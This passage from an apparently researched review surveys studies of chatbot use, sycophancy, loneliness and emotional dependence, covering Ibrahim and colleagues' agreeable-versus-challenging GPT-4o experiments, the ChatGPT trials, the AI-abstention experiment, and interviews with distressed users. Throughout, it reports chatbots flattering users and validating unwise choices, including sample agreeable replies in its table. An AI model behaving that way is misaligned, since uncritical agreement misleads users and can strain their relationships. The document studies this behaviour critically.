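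*Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy* describes a therapist who used ChatGPT during exposure with a patient who had panic disorder and a severe fear of vomiting. From the 24th session, whenever her anxiety was high, the patient answered general knowledge questions aloud for seven minutes at a time. The therapist explained beforehand that this was a time-limited aid, so that it wouldn't become a safety behaviour. The patient said her anxiety fell within seconds. Under inhibitory learning theory, such fast relief could be a drawback because she may have credited the quiz for getting her through, a risk that the time limit reduces but doesn't remove.

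For patients who already ask a chatbot for reassurance, Zaboski and colleagues propose treating the habit like any other compulsion. A patient might begin by allowing one question per worry, with no follow-ups or rephrasing. Next they would make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, then without consulting it at all, and compare what they feared with what happened. The therapist should leave harmless uses alone, since a patient who ends up unable to draft an email has only replaced one problem with another, and should watch for the patient taking the same questions to search engines or relatives.

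Patients can also instruct the chatbot to refuse to reassure them. Current models don't always follow such instructions, and a frightened person can open a new chat without them. Some patients might repeatedly test the chatbot to make sure it still refuses, which would be a new form of checking. Nobody has yet tested any of these steps in patients.

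## Three weeks of agreeable advice and people's close relationships

In Pan and colleagues' study of one man with panic disorder, it was unclear whether ChatGPT had replaced his calls to family and friends. Ibrahim and colleagues used experiments to test whether an agreeable chatbot changes what people expect from friends and family, and whom they turn to for advice. Between January and April 2026, they ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and 12,766 conversations, and filed their main predictions in advance.

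### Three versions of one model

Every conversation used the same version of GPT-4o with the same settings. The team changed only the hidden text the model received before the conversation, except that the neutral version also had a second step that edited the reply. The replies in this table are invented responses to a user who has refused to help a sister move house because she forgot the user's birthday.

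| Version | How the team made it | What it might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Hidden instructions to be sycophantic | "You're right to protect your time. She can't forget your birthday and then expect favours." |
| Neutral | No instructions about taking sides, then a second step that removed any validating language | "You could tell her why you're upset, or offer to help for part of the day." |
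| Challenging | The neutral version's instructions, plus a hidden exchange in which the user asks it to point out flaws and contradictions | "You were hurt that she made no effort for you. Refusing to help does the same to her." |

The neutral version helps separate the effect of agreement from that of disapproval, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments combined. But it is less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, because the team edited out the validation that GPT-4o tends to add by default.

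The editing may also have removed warranted sympathy. "It hurts when someone forgets" counts as validating language, though it would be true even if the user were wrong to refuse. Any difference between the agreeable and neutral versions could therefore come partly from warmth. Cheng's team found that a chatty tone made no difference to how right people felt they were, but didn't ask about friends and family.

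### What people want, and what the agreeable version supplied

In the first study, 228 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on, but did not talk to a chatbot. Half then thought of someone close to them and half thought of an AI chatbot. They rated how important it would be to get each of four things from a conversation with that person or chatbot: emotional support, esteem support (being made to feel capable and valued), information and certainty. People associated emotional and esteem support mainly with friends and family.

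In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with the agreeable or the neutral version. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated it higher on emotional and esteem support. A chatbot could therefore provide, in one conversation, the kinds of support that people usually look for in someone close. But the ratings measured how supported people felt, and friends also give practical help, such as moving furniture.

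### Expecting more effort from a confidant

In the third study, each of the 592 participants named the person they would normally go to about their situation, then discussed it with the agreeable or the neutral version of the chatbot. Afterwards they predicted how much effort it would take to make that person understand.

People who had used the agreeable version expected more effort (Cohen's d = 0.18). In a random pair with one person from each group, the agreeable version's user would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions had the same effect. How close people felt to their confidant made no detectable difference.

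Nobody went on to have the conversation, so we don't know whether the prediction was right. It may have been, since a man who has just heard that he was right to skip his brother's wedding has a firmer position to defend, and his mother may well be harder to win over. Everyone in this study used a chatbot, so the neutral version could have lowered expectations of effort, for instance by helping people put the problem into words.

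Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. They tested four possible intermediate steps: how helpful the chat was, how easy it was, how certain it left people, and how well people felt the chatbot understood them. For example, if the agreeable version raised feeling understood by one point, and each extra point went with 0.1 points more expected effort, they would attribute 0.1 points of the effect to feeling understood.

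The experiment supports only the first of those two numbers, because the team randomly assigned the chatbot but not how understood people felt. A woman whose husband rarely listens may feel unusually well understood by a chatbot and also expect talking to him to be hard work, for reasons that predate the study. Her answers would strengthen the apparent link. The four ratings probably also rise and fall together, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one of them. The analysis can show whether the data fit the idea that feeling understood by a chatbot makes people seem like harder work, but establishing it would take an experiment that changes how understood people feel while keeping ease and certainty the same.

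### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The main study analysed 1,364 people, recruited to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. The team randomly assigned them to the agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week for three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns.

Participants chose their topics from a pool of 16, all about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The team picked these topics because uncritical support could do harm. "Sycophancy" therefore describes the agreeable version better than it did in Cheng's live chat, where some participants may have deserved the support. For the same reason, the results probably overstate what would happen if people asked mostly about harmless decisions.

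Each week, participants rated how likely they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. Those with the agreeable version came to rate themselves nearly as likely to go to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the effect on the gap between the two ratings at d = 0.19. The ratings measure only intentions, and participants gave them while being paid to talk to the chatbot four times a week. The survey before the study covered AI chatbots in general, so it can't provide a baseline for opinions of one particular chatbot.

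People with the agreeable version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral version (d = 0.20). This 0.19-point gap could mean that everyone was slightly less satisfied, or that about one person in five dropped a whole point while the rest stayed the same, which would matter more to those people.

The study detected no change in how much time people spent with others, so it found no sign that they were staying home with a chatbot instead of seeing friends. It did find some sign that they enjoyed their time with others a little less.

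That sign is tentative. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the four main outcomes the team named in advance: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong), self-enhancement (an inflated view of oneself) and preferring AI to people as a source of advice. If researchers test ten unrelated measures and there is no real effect on any of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for the effect on satisfaction runs from roughly d = 0.05 to 0.35, so the true effect could be negligible.

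The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly answers only compare the chatbots with each other. They can't show whether people with the agreeable version became less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot, or whether the neutral version helped its users.

It is also unclear why satisfaction would differ. Ibrahim and colleagues favor the explanation that a chatbot offers understanding without the effort it normally takes, so human conversation seems poor by comparison. More mundanely, people may have acted on the advice, which was less considerate of others and more focused on the user when it came from the agreeable version. Someone who follows such advice and refuses to help a sister may have a worse week with her, whatever they feel about chatbots. The team's later experiment on blame found no sign that one agreeable conversation makes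 people blame the other person more, which removes a third explanation but not these two.

The study did not find larger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. That is mildly reassuring about isolated people, but a study of this size can easily miss differences between subgroups when the overall effect is this small.

### How the challenging version fared

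About 16% of participants with a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions, and that share did not differ significantly between the three versions, including the one that argued with people. A $10 completion bonus may have kept some participants going, and ordinary users don't get one.

Three weeks with the agreeable version did not leave people in a detectably better mood than three weeks with the neutral or the challenging one. This is probably the most useful result for developers, since a common defence of agreeable chatbots is that they comfort people. The result weakens that defence, at least for people who aren't in crisis. The study gives little evidence of how someone with severe depression would respond to a chatbot that lists the contradictions in their thinking.

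### Feeling understood without its usual benefits

Psychologists who study couples use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for the sense that a partner understands, values and supports you. According to *Spillover Effects When Taking Turns in Dyadic Coping*, people who see their partners this way feel better, more secure and closer to them. They may also be more willing to give support when their partner needs it. Reis writes in *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility* that people who feel a stronger sense of community with those around them may be more comfortable admitting they could be wrong.

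Ibrahim and colleagues measured humility because of this work. If feeling understood always had the same effects, an agreeable chatbot should make people happier, humbler and perhaps kinder. The three-week study found no advantage in mood, and the paper's conclusions don't include a gain in humility.

The difference may arise because being understood by a friend usually involves more than agreement. A friend who hears about the forgotten birthday might know that the sister has just lost her job, and can understand the user's hurt without agreeing about the move. The friend also has problems of their own, and listening to them is part of the relationship. A chatbot that simply agrees makes the user feel understood but offers no new view of the sister, and the user doesn't have to listen to its problems in return. This is an interpretation, since none of the five studies compared a chatbot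 with an actual friend.

### Which version people choose

In the last study, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation with each of the three versions, labelled only A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who picked the agreeable version were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging version to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So people don't seem to have mistaken agreement for good advice, and many wanted something other than advice.

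Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be enough to protect them. Two other experiments suggest that people's preference for agreement has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions and another 198 got feedback on emails, each using one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated a version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model, but they rated two versions told to be more sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for the sycophantic versions.

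*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample of 1,500 people, who made decisions about money, policy and fairness. Their answers could affect whether they got the same chatbot for a later decision. People found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together after talking to it than similar people who had no chatbot.

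These findings fit with Ibrahim's better than they first appear to. Ibrahim's participants chose between an agreeable chatbot, one with the usual validation removed, and one set up to point out flaws. People seem to object to a chatbot that is less agreeable than they are used to, but they don't much prefer one that is more agreeable. How much agreeableness they want may also depend on the subject, since few people asking about a stock market forecast need to feel understood.

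The same distinction matters for preference training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies and found that people preferred somewhat more validating replies on average, often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. Training on such choices will push models somewhat towards agreement, but part of the preference reflects good judgement.

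People also differ in how much support they can get elsewhere. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants complained of "pandering" and called the chatbot a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people. One said that looking for affirming resources as a trans man could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Ibrahim's comparison between a chatbot and close others assumes that a person has someone close who would listen.

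### Would the shifts grow, fade or reverse?

Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects would build up or level off over months. The effects might build up if the user stops telling a friend about the sister, because the friend would then know less of the story next time and explaining it would take more effort. The prediction from the third study would then come true because people acted on it.

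*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that some effects fade. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning more or less likely to joke, claim feelings and share things about itself. This differs from sycophancy, since a friendly chatbot can still disagree, but both make a chatbot more appealing at first.

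In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because ratings of the reserved versions had risen. Ratings of feeling understood by the chatbot also fell, by an average of 1.7 points a week across all versions. A choice made after three turns, as in Ibrahim's last study, may therefore exaggerate how much people would prefer an agreeable chatbot after a month.

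Some effects faded, but at the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were still nearly 6 points keener on future AI companionship than those who had used reserved ones. If agreement works the same way, people might keep going to a chatbot for advice after it has stopped making them feel especially understood. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in loneliness and social connection between the two kinds of chatbot, and their estimate was precise enough to make an effect as large as d = 0.2 unlikely. They didn't measure satisfaction with particular conversations, so this doesn't contradict Ibrahim's result, but it suggests that small changes in perception need not lead to loneliness within a month.

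The chatbot in the three-week study started each session knowing nothing about the user, but many products now remember earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to strengthen the effects, because a chatbot that already knows the background takes even less effort to talk to. Jain and colleagues found some support for this. Of the kinds of history they tested, stored user profiles raised agreement most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

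However, more agreement does not necessarily mean a closer bond. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but its memory of earlier sessions had no detectable effect on this. Kirk and colleagues also found few effects of memory. Neither trial lasted long enough for a chatbot to collect a year's worth of details about someone's private life.

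Akbulut's results do resemble the shift in where people go for advice. After five days with a chatbot that had no personal information or one that remembered earlier sessions, people were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Comfort with asking friends and experts held steady when the chatbot had read people's answers to a long questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. That explanation is speculative, and because the study had no group that went without AI, the decline in comfort could have come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice.

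Real chatbots may also agree less consistently than the version in the trial. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader on about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic was grading its own product with its own model, and another developer's figures could be much higher. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, a Claude user would get unwarranted support in some conversations but a more balanced answer in most, and so would be exposed to less sycophancy than Ibrahim's participants were.

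*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that two weeks without AI assistants made ChatGPT users less lonely and more sociable, so at least some social effects of chatbot use may be reversible. A longer version of Ibrahim's study could test this directly by taking the agreeable chatbot away halfway through and continuing to ask participants about their friends. Interviewing the friends as well would make the results more convincing.

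## Amount of use, loneliness and dependence

The trials of agreeable and friendly chatbots mostly set how often people talked to the chatbot and varied how it behaved. Outside a study, people choose how much to use one, and the heaviest users may have been lonelier to begin with.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a 28-day trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The team paid $100 to those who finished, but only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited did.

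The team randomly assigned each person to one of three modes and one of three conversation types, which made nine groups of about 109 people. One mode was text, and the other two were spoken, with hidden instructions that made the voice either more engaging than ChatGPT's usual one or more distant and professional. The conversation types were a daily personal topic (such as a treasured memory), a daily practical topic (such as budgeting), and no set topic.

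Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use. The team measured loneliness and socializing before the trial, but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so it missed any change in those two during the first week.

Neither the mode nor the conversation type had a detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. With roughly 327 people in each mode, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.22 between two modes, so large effects are unlikely. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT itself made people lonelier.

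An earlier summary, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to voice. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time chatting. Comparing people with equal usage loses much of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Suppose voice leads everyone to talk for longer, so that a typical voice user talks for ten minutes a day and a typical text user for five. The text users who reach ten minutes are then unusual, perhaps because they are lonely. Comparing them with typical voice users would make voice look protective even if it had no effect on loneliness. Something like this may have happened, since the most common assignment among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

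Across all the groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socializing less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes may reflect trends in the wider population rather than an effect of ChatGPT. For example, bad weather could have kept people at home.

Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and OpenAI has since replaced the models behind it. The lack of a difference between the two voices tested is therefore weak evidence about current ones.

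### Why heavy users might be lonelier anyway

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it far more. In the trial's best-known finding, more time with the chatbot correlated with greater loneliness at the end, less socializing, and higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. Among the tenths of participants who used it most, socializing fell significantly over the month, and dependence and problematic use rose.

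Researchers did not assign these people to heavy use. Phang and colleagues found that participants' emotional state at the start influenced both how they used the chatbot and how they felt at the end. Researchers can partly correct for this by adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start, but this adjustment doesn't account for anything that happens during the month.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 participants have a bad month because of events such as a job loss or a breakup. They talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day, and their loneliness rises by half a point. The other 80 talk to it for five minutes a day, and their loneliness doesn't change. The heavy users finish the month half a point lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot affected no one.

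Heavy use could still have made people lonelier, or heavy use and loneliness could each have increased the other. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it, but the direction of influence is unclear there too. A trial would have to assign people different amounts of use to test whether the amount affects loneliness or dependence.

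### Emotional use is concentrated in a few people

OpenAI also studied ChatGPT users outside the trial. Phang and colleagues had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and no human read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

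The researchers compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", people who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Power users had more emotional conversations on every measure. But among the roughly 6,000 power users whose records the researchers examined most closely, the majority showed most kinds of emotional content rarely or never. Such content appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a handful of people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Because power users were selected for heavy use, the share of all ChatGPT users who regularly show emotional content is probably much smaller than a tenth.

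An average can easily hide such a group. If a chatbot made one user in a hundred one point lonelier on a four-point scale and had no effect on the rest, the average score would rise by 0.01, and a trial of 981 people would almost certainly miss it.

The team followed power users for up to three months. Most showed no change or a decline in emotional content, while a small number showed a steady rise. OpenAI didn't know what else was happening in these people's lives, so it couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a divorce, caused the increase. Its survey was also limited to the 4,076 people who chose to respond to a pop-up. Among them, power users were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did.

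### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* is a mid-2026 experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The team randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

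Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). That would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 46th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

People in the two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. In daily surveys, they listed more interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They didn't work measurably less. Their mood and general well-being didn't change detectably either, so the benefit seems to have been limited to their social lives.

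These participants mostly didn't use ChatGPT for comfort. Asked what they used it for most often, 84.4% said productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about everyday contact than about emotional support. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. A woman who asks a colleague to fix a spreadsheet, rather than getting it done sooner with ChatGPT, may learn in passing that his mother is in hospital.

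That is a form of displacement, though it probably doesn't explain everything. Only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly described turning to people for things that AI would otherwise have provided. Others mentioned free time, fewer distractions or a deliberate effort to see people. About 42% described better social interactions, and about the same share reported little or no change.

Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was −0.16. This doesn't necessarily mean the benefit had grown, because the ranges around the two estimates overlap and only 442 people answered the later survey. It is also unclear why the benefit lasted. The two-week group reported using AI less than the control group even after the ban ended, but the account records some of them shared showed no significant difference in use.

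The experiment has some weak points. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had made that effort may have been more inclined to notice benefits. People who complied for two weeks also earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, and could have spent the extra money on socializing. In the two-week group, 86% stayed to the end, compared with 74% of the control group. This difference would exaggerate the effect if the control participants who left were mostly the sociable ones, or hide part of it if they were mostly the lonely ones. The team reweighted the data to account for the uneven dropout and got similar results.

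Daily time on AI made no detectable difference to the effect of stopping, though the heaviest users should have gained most if minutes of use were the problem. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years. That may be right, but early adopters could differ from latecomers in other ways, and the study left out anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

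### Whether heavy use is an addiction

The words "addictive" and "dependent" appear often in discussions of heavy chatbot use. Clinicians usually call an activity an addiction only if, beyond spending long hours on it, the person has lost control over it, continues despite serious harm, and feels ill or distressed without it. Craving is also common.

Session length is a poor guide to problematic use. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed people who used companion chatbots (products designed for friendship or romance) and found that longer sessions went with higher scores for problematic use. The correlation was only 0.25, so session length accounted for about 6% of the variation in those scores. Loneliness was more closely related to problematic use, with a correlation of 0.36. Many companion users aren't heavy users. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive? How AI companions affect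 our mental health* reports that just 15% of the companion users in one survey logged on every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

The abstention experiment also gives some evidence against calling ordinary use an addiction. Of the people who completed the two weeks, 81% stayed off AI throughout, and the group's mood didn't get detectably worse, although one might expect it to if many were in withdrawal. But the team recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to stop. Anyone who felt unable to go two weeks without ChatGPT would have turned that down, so the study probably excluded the people who might be addicted.

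"Emotional dependence" seems the better term for what the questionnaires measure, because it doesn't imply a diagnosis or that the cure is fewer hours of use. A student who spends three hours a day with ChatGPT on statistics homework may have no problem, while someone who asks it thirty times a day, for two minutes each time, whether their heartbeat is normal probably does. Zaboski and colleagues leave hours out of their clinical scores for much the same reason.

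### Relief in a single session

Short experiments have found that companion chatbots make people feel less lonely. The best-known are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, run in April 2023, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that the team presented as a person. The table gives average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

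| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human stranger each reduced loneliness by about seven points. These within-group effects were small (d about 0.25). YouTube reduced loneliness by three points, which was not significant, so the chatbot reduced it by under four points more than a video did. People who talked to the chatbot also felt less lonely afterwards than they had predicted.

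The groups are small because the team had to exclude many participants. It recruited 601 people and excluded 305 for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of a confusingly worded question, though the results held when it included them. It also excluded the 63% of the disguised-chatbot group who realized it was a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a model older than GPT-4, so a current one might do better.

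De Freitas and colleagues also report that an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week of daily use. In another experiment, they found that relief depended more on whether the chatbot made people feel heard than on how capably it handled the conversation.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a two-week trial. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student they didn't know, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But on a standard loneliness questionnaire on day 15, only those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start, and chatting with Sam had reduced loneliness no more than journaling.

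Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students were more likely to return kindness to a person than to Sam, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks that giving support may be what was missing with Sam. A fellow first-year can also become a friend, which may matter too. The students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine after the trial.

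The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because De Freitas's 15-minute experiment measured how people felt immediately after a chat, while the UBC questionnaire measured loneliness after two weeks. The UBC researchers say their trial doesn't show that chatbots do harm. They add that people with fewer chances to meet others than a first-year student, such as isolated older adults, might benefit more.

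### Following people for a year

Longer studies have had to rely on correlations. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given time, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

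Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had risen also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This fits a vicious circle, but the pattern appeared only on their single-question measure of isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict lower connection.

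In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn's explanation is that people's general sense of connection is stable and a chatbot is unlikely to change it much in a few months. That's plausible, but the single question may also have picked up noise, or there may be no effect. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

Knowing which change came first helps but doesn't establish cause. Suppose a man's closest friendship fades over eight months. He starts talking to a chatbot in the third month, when the friend stops suggesting plans, and feels very isolated by the seventh. His chatbot use rose before his isolation but didn't cause it. The surveys covered events such as breakups and moving house, but a friendship that fades gradually has no specific date for respondents to report.

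Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied whether chatbots displace time with other people among users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

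Both links were weak, and multiplying them gives an indirect association of about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot involvement. The team measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, so it couldn't tell which came first. A person who becomes depressed may then see fewer people and talk to characters more.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched companion users with similar people and compared how each group's language changed over time, to approximate an experiment. Users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts. This method removes the effect of longstanding differences between the groups, but not of whatever made someone start using a companion when they did. Users also wrote more about grief, which suggests that some may have turned to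 a companion because somebody had died.

### How relief today can go with loneliness later

A chatbot could lower loneliness every time someone uses it and still raise it over a year. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 40 on a 100-point scale, and an evening chat lowers it by 7 points until bedtime. Because she feels better, she skips one call a week to a friend. Each skipped call raises her underlying loneliness by half a point.

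After 12 weeks she starts the evening at 46, and a chat lowers her loneliness score to 39. After 20 weeks she starts at 50 and finishes at 43, which is lonelier than she was before the first chat. A researcher who measured her before and after each chat would record a 7-point improvement every time. These numbers are made up, and her starting score rises only because the example assumes she skips calls with her friend. If she only chats after her friend has gone to bed, she skips no calls, and the chats relieve her loneliness without raising her starting score.

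Chatbot use can also lead to more contact with other people. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half used AI to prepare for it and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Both groups used AI, so the difference came from what they used it for. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) likewise concludes that some users gain social confidence while others risk becoming more isolated. The average effect across both kinds of user could be near zero.

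None of these studies can show the whole pattern. The 15-minute experiments were far too short to detect skipped calls, and participants in the year-long surveys chose their own AI use. The abstention experiment randomly assigned people to give up all AI use, so it can't separate the effect of losing a late-night confidant from that of losing help with spreadsheets.

A better trial would recruit people who already talk to a chatbot when they feel low and randomly assign some of them a daily limit for at least six months. It would measure their loneliness just before and after chats and in the morning before any chat, and record whom they called or met. If chats kept bringing relief but morning loneliness gradually became worse among people without a limit than among those with one, both claims would be true. If morning loneliness stayed level, the relief would have come without detectable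 harm. A third group that texted another person every day, as the UBC students did, would show how much relief a chatbot gives compared with the human contact it might replace.

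## Immediate access as a benefit

A daily limit on chatbot use would take away some people's only source of help at night. How much a chatbot helps or harms someone depends partly on what they would have done without it. Using one may be worse for a man than phoning his sister, but if he would otherwise have lain awake until morning, it helps him as long as it is better than that.

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no treatment. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites UK figures in which half of patients waited at least 45 days between referral and their second appointment, and a tenth waited at least 251 days. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Effectiveness of a Fully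 Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries got minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

More therapists would shorten the waits, but some people also avoid help because they feel ashamed or don't want to be a burden. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reports both concerns in Reddit discussions, where people valued chatbots for being anonymous, non-judgemental and always available, and liked not having to give anything in return. Even a free appointment the next day would offer only some of these benefits.

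### Twenty people in the UK

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people for about an hour each. All reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety, OCD or post-traumatic stress disorder, and all used chatbots for support, mostly ChatGPT. Sixteen did so at least once a day, much more often than most people who turn to chatbots when distressed. The researchers left out people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so the interviews offer little evidence about delusions.

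Eleven participants talked about immediacy. A 62-year-old woman dealing with a family conflict had heard that she might wait four months or more for professional help, but she could open ChatGPT at two in the morning and get an answer. A 31-year-old woman expected to wait about two weeks if she paid for therapy and much longer if she didn't, and she wanted something instant when she felt panicked. A 55-year-old man liked being able to ask ChatGPT from the sofa or at work, and now tried it before Google.

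Others told chatbots things they would not tell a person. A 23-year-old man felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had held back from his therapist. When his father was diagnosed with cancer, he asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying, so that his father wouldn't have to carry his worries too. A 46-year-old man asked Microsoft's Copilot about sexual anxiety, which he found very hard to raise with a doctor.

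A listener who never judges may also seldom object. One participant liked being able to reject advice and ask for something else. Purohit and Heuer call this an illusion of control, because someone in distress may steer away from the advice they need, whereas a therapist can decide when to stay on a subject. Another participant considered ChatGPT a friend because "it'll never lie to me". None of the 20 participants mentioned false information from chatbots, so they either hadn't encountered any or hadn't noticed it.

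Participants thought chatbots suited everyday worries and mild or moderate distress, but not crises, trauma or complicated social situations. They also missed the depth of a relationship with a therapist who gradually pieces things together. A woman who had relied on ChatGPT after giving birth said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral.

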